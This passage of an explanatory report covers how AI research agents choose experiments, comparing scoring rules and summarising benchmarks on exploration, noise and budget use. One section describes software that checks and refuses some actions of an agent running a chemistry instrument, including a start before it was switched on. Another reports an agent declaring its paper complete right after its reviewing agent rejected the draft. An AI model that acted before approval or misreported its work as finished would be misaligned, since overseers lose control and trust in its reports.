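| Z | 60 | 60 | 52 | $60 + 52\kappa$ |

Z is a reasonable compromise, but the agent won't choose it at any value of $\kappa$, because Z beats X only when $\kappa$ is above 0.60 and beats Y only when $\kappa$ is below 0.47. The agent runs X when $\kappa$ is below 0.53 and Y when it is above. DeepScientist's weights are equivalent to $\kappa = 0.5$ here, which gives scores of 90 for X, 87.5 for Y and 86 for Z.

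One idea dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of ideas that no other idea dominates, and it includes X, Y and Z. Z scores 60 on exploitation and 52 on exploration. On a plot of the two scores, the straight line from X to Y has an exploration value of 57 where exploitation is 60. Z therefore lies below the line, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. If Z's exploration value were 58, Z would have the highest weighted sum, but only for $\kappa$ between 0.52 and 0.54.

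Ordinary UCB has the same limitation, because it is a weighted sum of predicted mean and standard deviation. De Ath and colleagues treat these as two competing objectives and point out that UCB picks one point on the Pareto front, while other points on the front offer different tradeoffs. In the running example, UCB selects candidate B only for a narrow range of $\kappa$, and if B's standard deviation were 3.7 instead of 4, UCB would not select it for any $\kappa$.

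Skipping Z may not be a mistake. If the weights correctly describe what a point on each criterion is worth, Z is worth less than the winner. An agent with two trials can also run both X and Y, whose average scores of 62.5 for exploitation and 52.5 for exploration are slightly better than Z's. Skipping Z is a real loss when the agent has one trial left, or when a single idea has to do reasonably well on every criterion.

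An agent that wants an idea that does well on both exploitation and exploration can score each idea by the lower of its two scores. If those lower scores are 10 for idea X, 40 for idea Y and 52 for idea Z, the agent runs Z.

### Unequal scales and double counting

The weights in a formula can be a poor guide to how much each criterion affects the choice. Suppose a language model rates ideas for utility and exploration, and the utility ratings have a standard deviation of 3 while the exploration ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If the two ratings are uncorrelated and have equal weights, exploration accounts for 98% of the variance in the sum, so the agent will rank its ideas almost entirely by exploration value.

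The usual way to make criteria comparable before adding them is to rescale each one so that its ratings on the current list run from 0 to 1. With this method, adding an idea that nobody would run can change which of two other ideas scores higher. Suppose ideas P, Q and R are rated (80, 40), (70, 60) and (60, 40) on two criteria. After rescaling, P's total is 1 and Q's is 1.5. Adding a hopeless idea, S, rated (60, 0), widens the range of the second criterion. P's total then rises to 1.67 while Q's stays at 1.5, so P overtakes Q. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For example, 0 could mean no improvement and 100 a gain of five points of accuracy.

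Dividing by a reference score, as Ko and colleagues do, makes the effect of $\beta$ depend on the task. With $\beta = 0.5$, raising an accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82 counts as much as a difference of 5 percentage points in confidence, while halving an error rate of 0.02 counts as much as a difference of 100 percentage points. The same $\beta$ therefore produces far more exploration on the accuracy task than on the error-rate task.

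Double counting can be hard to spot because criteria with different names may measure nearly the same thing. For example, a language model that favors an idea will probably rate it highly for both utility and quality. Suppose every rating has a standard deviation of 10, and utility and quality have a correlation of 0.9. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 19.5, so if all weights are 1, these two exploitation ratings together count about twice as much as a single exploration rating. Before setting weights, an agent can check the correlations between its ratings and average those that are nearly duplicates. Adding an exploration bonus to expected improvement (EI) would also count uncertainty twice, because EI already rewards it.

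### Products and shortfalls

The same ratings can lead to any of the three ideas, depending on how the agent combines them.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 90 | 87.5 | 86 | X |
| Exploitation × exploration | 850 | 3,800 | 3,120 | Y |
| Utility × quality × exploration | 72,250 | 152,000 | 187,200 | Z |
| Largest shortfall from 100 (lower is better) | 90 | 60 | 48 | Z |

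A product, $\prod_i v_i^{w_i}$, penalises an idea heavily for a very low rating on any criterion. The second and third rows differ only because the third counts exploitation twice. Changing a criterion's units does not affect how a product ranks ideas, but moving the criterion's zero point does. If the exploration scale ran from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the product in the second row would select X.

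Multiplying scores by weights can rank the worse candidate first when scores are negative. A score of −10 times a weight of 0.1 is −1, which beats a score of −5 times a weight of 0.9, even though the second candidate has both the better score and the higher weight. *Counterfactual Credit Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which multiplies UCB scores by weights, first subtracts the lowest score on the list so that none is negative. Multiplication is easiest to justify when one factor is a probability, because the product is then an expected value and nobody has to choose a weight. For example, a gain of 5 points with a 40% chance of working code has an expected value of 2 points.

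The last row of the table uses Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point $z$:

$$g(x) = \max_i\, w_i\,\bigl(z_i - v_i(x)\bigr).$$

The agent runs the candidate with the lowest $g$. With equal weights and an ideal of 100 on both scores, this is the candidate whose lower score is highest. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can reach every point on the Pareto front with some choice of weights. However, it ignores everything except the worst criterion, so an idea at (90, 52) would only tie with Z at (60, 52). Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall to $g$ breaks such ties in favor of the better idea.

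If the agent doesn't know which weights to use, it can draw new ones at random before each trial. Joshua Knowles introduced this approach in 2006 as ParEGO. At each step, ParEGO uses a Chebyshev formula with random weights to combine the measured outcomes into one score, fits a surrogate to that score and runs the candidate with the highest EI. If the weight on exploitation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and exploration gets the rest, a Chebyshev rule applied to the three ideas above would select Y 44% of the time, X 31% and Z 25%. An ordinary sum with random weights would still never select Z.

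The formula may matter less in practice than this example suggests. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) presents PriMO, a tuning method that uses EI with randomly weighted sums. Replacing the sum with a scalarisation based on hypervolume, a measure explained below, made the results marginally worse. Replacing EI had a much larger effect. Thompson sampling did worse than EI, and a confidence-bound rule did worst.

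### Rewarding a better set of options

Sometimes the agent has to deliver a range of options for a person to choose from later, such as models that trade accuracy against speed. It can then value a trial by how much the trial improves the whole Pareto front. One measure of this improvement is the increase in hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with three or more criteria) of the region the results dominate, down to a chosen reference point.

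Suppose two tested models score (8, 3) and (3, 8) for accuracy and speed, and the reference point is (0, 0). Together they cover an area of $24 + 24 - 9 = 39$. A new model at (5, 5) would add 4, and one at (9, 3) would add 3, so the agent prefers (5, 5), which no weighted sum would rank first. Expected hypervolume improvement extends this to uncertain results:

$$\mathrm{EHVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{HV}(P \cup \{f(x)\}) - \mathrm{HV}(P)\bigr],$$

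where $P$ is the set of results so far and $f(x)$ is now a list of outcomes. A candidate that is equally likely to land at (6, 6) or (2, 2) would add 9 or nothing, so its EHVI is 4.5. Its average outcome, (4, 4), would add only 1.

Rescaling a criterion multiplies every area by the same factor, so unequal scales don't affect the ranking. Moving the reference point can, however. If the agent moves it to (−10, −10), the model at (9, 3) adds 13 and the one at (5, 5) still adds 4, so the agent now prefers the first. An agent that must recommend a single model also has little use for a full front, because mapping it would use part of the trial budget on tradeoffs that nobody wants.

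### Ranked goals with tolerances

People often find it easier to rank their goals than to weight them. An engineer might want the fastest model whose accuracy is within one point of the best. Chimera, which Florian Häse, Loïc Roch and Alán Aspuru-Guzik published in 2018 for chemistry experiments, builds a score from such statements. For goals in order of importance, with a tolerance $\delta_i$ for each, the underlying idea is to narrow the list step by step:

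$$S_i = \Bigl\{x \in S_{i-1} : v_i(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_{i-1}} v_i(x') - \delta_i\Bigr\}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the full list, and the agent takes the best remaining candidate on the last goal. Chimera turns these steps into a single smooth function that an ordinary optimiser can handle.

Suppose exploitation comes first and exploration second. With a tolerance below 25 points, only X passes the first step. Between 25 and 45, Z passes too and wins on exploration, and from 45 upwards Y wins. The tolerance serves the same purpose as a weight, but it is in units that a person can understand and check. It also creates a sharp cutoff. At a tolerance of 25, an idea with an exploitation score of 59 would drop out however good it was otherwise. The tolerance should therefore be larger than the noise in the scores, or chance will determine which candidates reach the second step.

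### Tournaments

A judge that compares two ideas at a time can take every criterion into account without giving any of them a number. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses to scientists, ranks its ideas in this way. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain that each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The scale predicts that A beats B with probability

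$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by $K(1-P)$ if it won and by $-KP$ if it lost. With $K = 32$, a common choice in chess, the winner of a match between two newcomers moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184.

Co-Scientist uses simulated debates of several turns to compare top-ranked hypotheses, focusing on novelty, correctness and testability. It uses a single quick comparison for lower-ranked ones. Most of its effort therefore goes to close decisions between the top hypotheses, much as it does under the elimination rules for noisy trials.

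In a tournament, the judge still weighs the criteria implicitly, because it has to decide how much novelty makes up for a doubtful mechanism. Its verdicts may not form a consistent order. For example, a judge might prefer whichever of two ideas is better on more criteria. If three ideas score (90, 50, 10), (50, 10, 90) and (10, 90, 50), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the winner of a knockout depends on which two ideas meet first.

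Language-model judges may favor whichever option comes first or whichever argument is longer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommends judging every pair in both orders and limiting the length of arguments. Comparing every pair among 100 ideas takes 4,950 matches. A Swiss system, which matches ideas with similar win-loss records, needs only about $\log_2 N$ rounds for $N$ ideas, according to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). For 100 ideas, that means seven rounds of 50 matches, or 700 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

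Whether a high rating predicts a good experiment is less clear. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist's Elo ratings come from the system's own judgements, not from independent ground truth. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would have given 2.5. Laboratory tests went better. Oncologists picked five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating leukemia, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells. But all five ranked highly, so these tests don't show whether lower-ranked drugs would have done worse. Foster and colleagues checked their tournament judges against real scores and found that the judges were right about two-thirds of the time.

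A numeric rule may work as well as a language model judge when the agent has real predictions. In the main runs by Ko and colleagues, a language model that compared pairs of programs and saw their predicted outputs reached an average percentile of 47.1. A rule that added a bonus to the predicted score reached 52.1, and an agent without predictions reached 45.4.

### Combine the outcomes first

When a trial has several measured outcomes, an agent that uses EI can combine them before or after it calculates the improvement. The two formulas look similar:

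$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max\Bigl(\sum_i w_i f_i - T^+,\, 0\Bigr)\Bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(f_i - f_i^+,\, 0)\bigr].$$

The first is the EI of the weighted sum, where $T^+$ is the best total so far. The second is the weighted sum of the EIs, where $f_i^+$ is the best result so far on criterion $i$.

Suppose accuracy and speed each have a weight of one half and the incumbent scores 70 on both. A candidate has a predicted mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8 on each, but any gain in one comes with an equal loss in the other. Its weighted total is always 70, so the expected improvement (EI) of the total is zero. The weighted sum of the separate EIs is 3.2, because it includes the possible gain on each criterion but not the matching loss on the other. An agent that ranked candidates by this sum would run this one before a candidate that was certain to gain a point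 on both. If accuracy and speed were independent, the EI of the total would be 2.3. The two formulas agree only if accuracy and speed rise and fall together.

Summing the expected improvements (EIs) on each criterion can also underestimate the improvement in the total. Suppose the agent has tested two models, which scored (80, 60) and (60, 80), and a third is certain to score (75, 75). If each criterion has a weight of one half, the third model raises the best total from 70 to 75. Yet the sum of its EIs is zero because it doesn't beat the best score of 80 on either criterion.

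If the weights describe how much each outcome matters in the final result, the agent should combine the outcomes into one score before estimating the value of each trial. The surrogate then has to predict how the outcomes vary together as well as how uncertain each one is. Exploration value is a property of the trial, not the result, so the agent should leave it out of that score. The knowledge gradient already measures exploration value in units of the final score, so an agent that can calculate it needs no separate exploration weight.

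### When a criterion should be a limit

Weighting a criterion assumes that gains on other criteria can make up for a poor result on it. That is false for memory use when a model needs 90 gigabytes and the GPU has 80. If no gain elsewhere could make up for violating a criterion, it should be a limit instead of a weighted term in the score.

When the agent doesn't know in advance whether a candidate will meet the limit, it can multiply EI by the chance that it does:

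$$\mathrm{EI}_c(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x) \times \Pr\bigl(x \text{ meets the limit}\bigr).$$

In 1998, Matthias Schonlau, William Welch and Donald Jones proposed multiplying a candidate's EI by its probability of meeting the limit. This assumes that a candidate's score is independent of whether it meets the limit. In the running example, A, B and C have EIs of 1.08, 1.15 and 1.58. If their chances of fitting in memory are 95%, 80% and 50%, the constrained values are 1.03, 0.92 and 0.79, so the agent runs A instead of C. Until a tested candidate meets the limit, there is no valid incumbent to improve on, so the agent can run the candidate most likely to meet the limit.

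The selection rule in MLE-World considers only programs that the model predicts will finish cleanly, so $1 - p$ is the chance that a program will not. The exploration bonus therefore favors programs that are more likely to crash, whereas constrained EI would penalize them. The bonus can still help if the model also underestimates those programs' scores, but the agent learns little from a crash about how good the idea was.

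If a trial fits within the remaining budget, an agent can weigh its cost against its expected gain, for example by using the reservation values from Weitzman's problem. A trial that costs more than the remaining budget is impossible, so it should not rank first, however large its expected gain.

### When the trial itself can do harm

Constrained EI can give a trial a high score despite a high chance of failure if the possible gain is large enough. This is sensible when a failure only wastes one trial, but not when it damages equipment or harms the users of a live service. Subtracting a penalty for risk has the same weakness. For example, if the penalty is 20 points multiplied by the chance of harm, an agent will accept a 10% chance of harm for any gain above 2 points.

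SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, runs a candidate only if it is very probably safe. In a simplified form, the rule is

$$\mu_g(x) - \kappa s_g(x) \ge h,$$

where $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of a safety measure and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value. Uncertainty now counts against a candidate instead of in its favor. Suppose $h = 50$ and $\kappa = 2$. A candidate with a predicted safety of 60 and a standard deviation of 3 passes, with a lower bound of 54. One with a prediction of 70 and a standard deviation of 12 fails, with a lower bound of 46.

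The agent starts from at least one candidate known to be safe and works outwards. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar candidates, so the second candidate would pass once trials nearby had cut its standard deviation to 8. SafeOpt runs the most uncertain of the passing candidates that could either be the best or extend the safe set. The agent may never reach an excellent candidate if everything between that candidate and the starting point looks unsafe.

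This protection depends on the surrogate's accuracy. If the second candidate's true standard deviation is 12 but the surrogate estimates it as 3, the lower bound becomes 64 and the agent runs the candidate immediately, with a 5% chance of harm. Nine independent trials like that would have a 36% chance of at least one harmful result. A 0-to-100 safety rating from a language model offers even less protection, because it has no standard deviation to subtract.

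Limits also work better when software outside the agent enforces them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose which samples to measure on a real chemistry instrument. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the number of injections and the list of samples, and software checked every request before it reached the instrument. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 actions, including an attempt to start measuring before the researcher had switched the agent on. The agent never exceeded its budget or used an unapproved method.

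About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted more measurements, but the interface had no way to amend the plan. A direct edit to the campaign record, outside the approval step, raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. Liu and colleagues add that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, so someone has to judge that before the agent starts.

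## How AI agents spend trial budgets in tests

When a language model picks experiments without an explicit scoring rule, researchers can learn how well it divides a trial budget between exploration and exploitation only by observing its choices. They first tested models on bandit problems and later on whole research campaigns.

### Language models on bandit tasks

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%, and the prompt listed the results so far. GPT-4 did badly with a basic prompt. In more than 60% of 20 longer runs, each lasting 500 rounds, it stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. A greedy rule fails in the same way. In other set-ups, models pressed all the buttons about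 equally often and never narrowed their choice.

The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, space to reason before answering, and a summary of each button's average payoff. The same prompt failed without the summary.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the available options a model tried at least once. Over 50 rounds, the largest Gemma2 model tried about 65% of the options when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty, although it had enough rounds to try all twenty twice. If the model chose which options to try without knowing anything about them, it would never try the best of the twenty in about 55% of runs. Ignorance of the right method doesn't explain this, because the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, and even then they took the greedy action in 64% of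 cases. Further training on the payoffs made the models explore more, but still too little.

Some newer models handle simple bandits well. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and varied only the options' names. The table gives cumulative regret, scaled so that always choosing the best option scores 0, choosing at random scores 0.5, and always choosing the worst scores 1. The ranges cover three noiseless versions of the task.

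| Model | Random letters and digits | Names that match the ranking | Names that reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |

When the names meant nothing, Gemini and Qwen matched the 0.15 score of a standard confidence-bound algorithm. When the worst option was called "Highest", Qwen and OLMo did worse than random choice, even though one trial of each option would have shown that the name was misleading. These names did not mislead Gemini, but it scored 0.56 on a clothing task with misleading product descriptions. Research ideas always come with descriptions, so this weakness matters more for a research agent than the good scores in the first column. Descriptions can also provide useful prior knowledge, as the second column shows, but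 an agent should stop relying on them when the results contradict them.

The models also explored much more when the payoffs were negative. An agent might therefore search differently if the same results were reported as negative numbers instead of positive ones.

Agents still sometimes commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to give a job to in each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, they usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often when it was the worse one. A confidence-bound rule mostly chose the better agent.

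### Results over a whole budget

In the six laboratory campaigns of Wen and Liu, the agent has far more candidates than trials, unlike in a bandit task, which offers many trials of a few options. The agent must find enough good designs and also rank unseen ones well. Ten pairings of a language model with agent software attempted each campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 runs passed. GPT-6 Astra passed 13 of its 18 runs, Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 8. The five weakest pairings together passed 6 of their 90 runs.

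| Campaign | Passed, of 30 | Found too few good designs | Ranked unseen designs poorly | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleases | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensors | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Propylene catalysts | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Suzuki reactions | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Oxygen-evolution catalysts | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic alloys | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Nearly half of the failing runs met one of the two requirements, and which one depended heavily on the campaign. For the oxygen-evolution catalysts, the final test covers a region that the agent can't measure, so its model has to extrapolate. By the second round, even the failing runs picked good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection would, depending on the campaign.

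In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models on AI research and tried to separate the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. The model under test proposes experiments, a second agent (always Opus 4.8) implements them, and the model under test interprets the results. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 GPU and handles one experiment at a time. Twenty models attempted each of eight tasks six times. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and used the best expert on each task as the baseline.

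On average, this baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though the ratio varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have improved more at reaching a good result early than at improving the final result.

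In these two tests, an agent gets a result within hours at most. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a greenhouse with four compartments. Each trial is a crop that occupies one compartment for 180 days under fixed climate settings. After a year, the agent recommends one set of settings, and the simulator scores it in weather the agent hasn't seen. On 48 sites, three low-cost models averaged margins of €28.0 to €29.6 per square metre. A standard grower's setting earned €29.3 without any experiments, and a Bayesian-optimisation method that started from this setting reached €33.6.

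That method had help the models lacked. Besides the grower's setting, it had a surrogate that Ding and Feng had tuned on earlier simulated crops. Without this help, ordinary Bayesian optimisation earned €7.3 less than the grower's setting in a pilot on eight sites. The comparison therefore shows the value of local knowledge at least as much as that of an acquisition function.

The models nearly always planted in two batches each year. In at least 94% of their runs with access to sensor readings, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so readings taken while those crops grew didn't influence any planting. A compartment planted on the first day is free again on day 182, and the last day for planting is day 183, so a compartment left empty until day 90 never gets a second crop. The Bayesian method held two compartments back until mid-season, but it gained nothing from the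 readings either. Its average was slightly higher in runs where it couldn't see them, though that difference may be chance.

The most favourable result on a small budget comes from chemistry. Liu and colleagues replayed data to Claude Opus 5 from a plate of 28 reaction mixtures that an agent had already measured on a real instrument, and limited Claude to between 1 and 28 measurements. Claude typically measured the best mixture on about its seventh attempt, while a random order would take 14.5 attempts on average. It found the best mixture in two of three runs with four measurements, and in all 14 runs with eight or more.

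Random order is a weak baseline, though. The plate held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, and the best mixture used potassium permanganate at the highest strength. A rule that started by measuring each oxidant at its highest strength would have found it within six measurements. That rule suits this particular plate, but an informed chemist or a simple algorithm might well have matched the agent, and Liu and colleagues tested neither. In the AgentX replay, random choice did about as well as policies that used an agent.

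Agents did worst on questions that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all of the engineering and wrote complete papers. One of each original paper's authors graded the agent's version on a six-point scale. The grades were 2 and 1, which both mean rejection.

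### Too little exploration, and sometimes too much

One agent in that study planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. The first method gave some encouraging results, and the agent committed to it after five hours without testing the others. Kirgis and colleagues had expected this problem because of pilot runs. They had barred the agents from starting to write in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the rule didn't help.

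Agents also searched narrowly in Wen and Liu's campaigns. Good magnetic alloys lie in two separate regions, and 9 of the 30 runs never reached the second. In one nuclease run, Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good enzymes, five more than it needed, but many were near copies, and they covered 142 families instead of the required 175.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares what models write about exploration with what they do. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Yet how strongly they expressed the intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their chosen candidates were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. These models avoided uncertain candidates and stayed closer to what they had already tested than all but one of the statistical rules in the comparison. Reasoning made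 this worse. Access to confidence bounds and expected improvement reduced the difference by roughly half, and agents with this access explored about as much as Thompson sampling once the researchers removed the history of past results.

That last finding suggests that the past results themselves cause the model to return to familiar candidates. The study also found that models overreact to each new result. In the scrambled-feedback tests, by contrast, some older models hardly reacted to results. A prompt that tells every agent to "pay attention to the data" could therefore help some agents and harm others.

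More exploration does not always help. In the biosensor campaign, an agent must find 21 good designs in 30 measurements, a 70% success rate. Runs that passed averaged that rate in their first batch of ten, while runs that failed reached it only in their last batch. An agent that finds four good designs in the first batch needs 17 more from the remaining 20 measurements. A run that uses its first batch mainly to gather information is therefore unlikely to pass, so prior knowledge matters more here than the balance between exploring and exploiting.

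Kirgis and colleagues also saw an agent explore for too long. They gave one of the two questions to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. The agent spent most of its money trying one hypothesis after another and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate solution.

### Reading noisy results

When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide whether to test a new candidate or repeat a promising one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured this choice for five language models in a simulated laboratory. On artificial data, one model relied on single readings instead of repeating enough of them, which exposes it to selection bias. But all five models, including the four without this fault, made a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy. Karim and Keon then replayed the campaigns of the model that repeated too little, adding a final round of repeats for its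 top candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by picking the wrong candidate. Repeats at the end don't help if the agent has already dropped a good candidate or never tested it.

In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also tended to combine several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

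A model could neglect repeats and still do well (on this measure Fable 5.1 scored 1.68, though with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81). One explanation is that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little noise in the scoring. When they ran 24 experiments nine times each, random variation was roughly a fifth of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. A single run is therefore enough to judge most changes, and repeats would use up computing that could test something new. Neglecting repeats would do more damage on a noisier problem.

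Agents can also measure noise when the task draws attention to it. They did so in most of Prime Intellect's runs, where a record required several seeds, so the difference between the two studies may come from the rules as much as from the models.

An agent wastes trials when it mistakes noise for success, and it may permanently drop a good idea when it mistakes noise for failure. Kirgis and colleagues found the second error in both of their main runs. The agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small, synthetic or hand-picked data sets and rejected them when they saw no effect. One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

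A negative result from a small experiment can be weak evidence against an idea, but the agents treated it as strong evidence. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it is not. A negative result would lower the chance that the idea is right only to 42%. If the experiment could detect a real effect 80% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, a negative result would lower that chance to 17%.

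Other evidence suggests that reading results is not the main problem. Ding and Feng had each of the three models and the Bayesian method recommend settings from the final records of 64 greenhouse campaigns. None did significantly better than whichever method had run the campaign. When the Bayesian method was given a model's records, it improved the recommendation by at most €1.7 on average, less than the €4.0 to €5.6 by which the models trailed it overall. But this test covers only the final recommendation, when there are a few finished crops to compare. An agent could read a table of final margins correctly and still misjudge, halfway through a campaign, which result to test again.

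An agent that predicts experiment results well could also save trials. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 experiments from four tasks. They gave each model a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then asked it to predict the next score. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores so far in that run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes it impossible to get below about 0.21. The best models are halfway between, at about 0.41. Such forecasts can rule out an experiment that would make the score much worse, but they can't reliably rank two ideas whose scores would differ only slightly.

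### Stopping with budget left

In both main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents left more than half of their money for model use unspent. They could check their remaining money and time at any point, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after its own reviewing agent had rejected the draft again. Unused money had no value to the agents, and their own reviews listed weaknesses that more experiments might have fixed.

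The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the opposite way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The software in that run restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, so the two results don't show that one model is more persistent than the other, but they suffice to show that forcing an agent to continue doesn't make it divide its budget well.

Other tests can hardly detect whether agents stop early. All 180 of Wen and Liu's runs completed every round, but each campaign has only three or four rounds, which the instructions state in advance. In TasteVal, a run normally continues until the time or computing budget is used up. The last part of that budget is useful, since 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution's test score in the last 10 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

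Agents may have the opposite problem with individual trials. Fable 5.1 seldom cancelled an experiment unless the code had a bug. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning between experiments. Before a trial, it often wrote a numerical prediction and listed the results that would make it abandon the trial. This version used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the usual version, but the confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may not have helped.

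### Weak ideas or weak choices?

An agent that starts from poor candidates can explore sensibly and still finish behind. Ding and Feng asked each model for a recommendation before it had run any experiments, so its final shortfall, measured in euros per square metre, can be split into the part present at the start and the part that arose during the experiments.

| Method | Starting point | Final result | Final gap to the Bayesian method | Part of the gap present at the start |
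|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian method | 29.3 | 33.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.4 | 29.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.9 | 28.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.4 | 28.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The starting point accounts for about 70% of DeepSeek's gap but only a quarter of GLM's. The rest arose during the search, where the Bayesian method gained €4.3 and the models gained €1.3 to €2.7. This split is rough, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve, and a better starting point might also have led to better trials. The split still suggests that most of GLM's gap would remain if GLM started from the grower's setting.

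The two researchers who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When those hypotheses failed, the agents replaced them with ideas that were each narrower and less interesting than the last. These agents needed either better follow-up ideas or better tests of their first ones.

A language model classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' solutions either, so a lack of original ideas does not explain the gap between models and experts. About 72% of the experts' entries combined published components, and another 20% only tuned a known recipe. On tasks like these, an agent gains more from choosing well among known ideas than from inventing new ones.

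Choosing well seems to be difficult in itself. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents 20 sets of real laboratory records, each cut off just before the researchers decided what to do next. The agents had to commit to a next step, and graders checked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's own decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Together, the five agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying something, but 21% of those that required a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

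In one task, a compound that kills cells had set off an unusually strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra then ranked the test first. Similar hints changed its decision in all five tasks where they tried this, with one run per task. They conclude that the model already has the knowledge it needs, but this hint supplies the principle for making the choice, which is much of the difficulty. The result shows that the model can apply the principle when someone points it out.

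The laboratory's decision is also an imperfect standard, because another experiment might have been as good or better. Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, is looking for partners and would produce such tasks for them at scale, so it has a commercial interest in current models scoring poorly on the benchmark.

### What these tests cannot show

The studies used models of very different strength. GLM-5.3 Flash, the best of the three models in the greenhouse, passed 2 of 18 laboratory campaigns, while GPT-6 Astra passed 13. The greenhouse results are therefore weak evidence of what a leading model would do with the same four compartments. Opus 4.8, which Kirgis and colleagues used for their main runs, scored 0.84 on TasteVal's measure, below the expert baseline, while Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. Opus 5.5 may also handle open-ended questions better, but TasteVal doesn't test those, and the GPT-5.6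 Sol rerun repeated most of the earlier failures.

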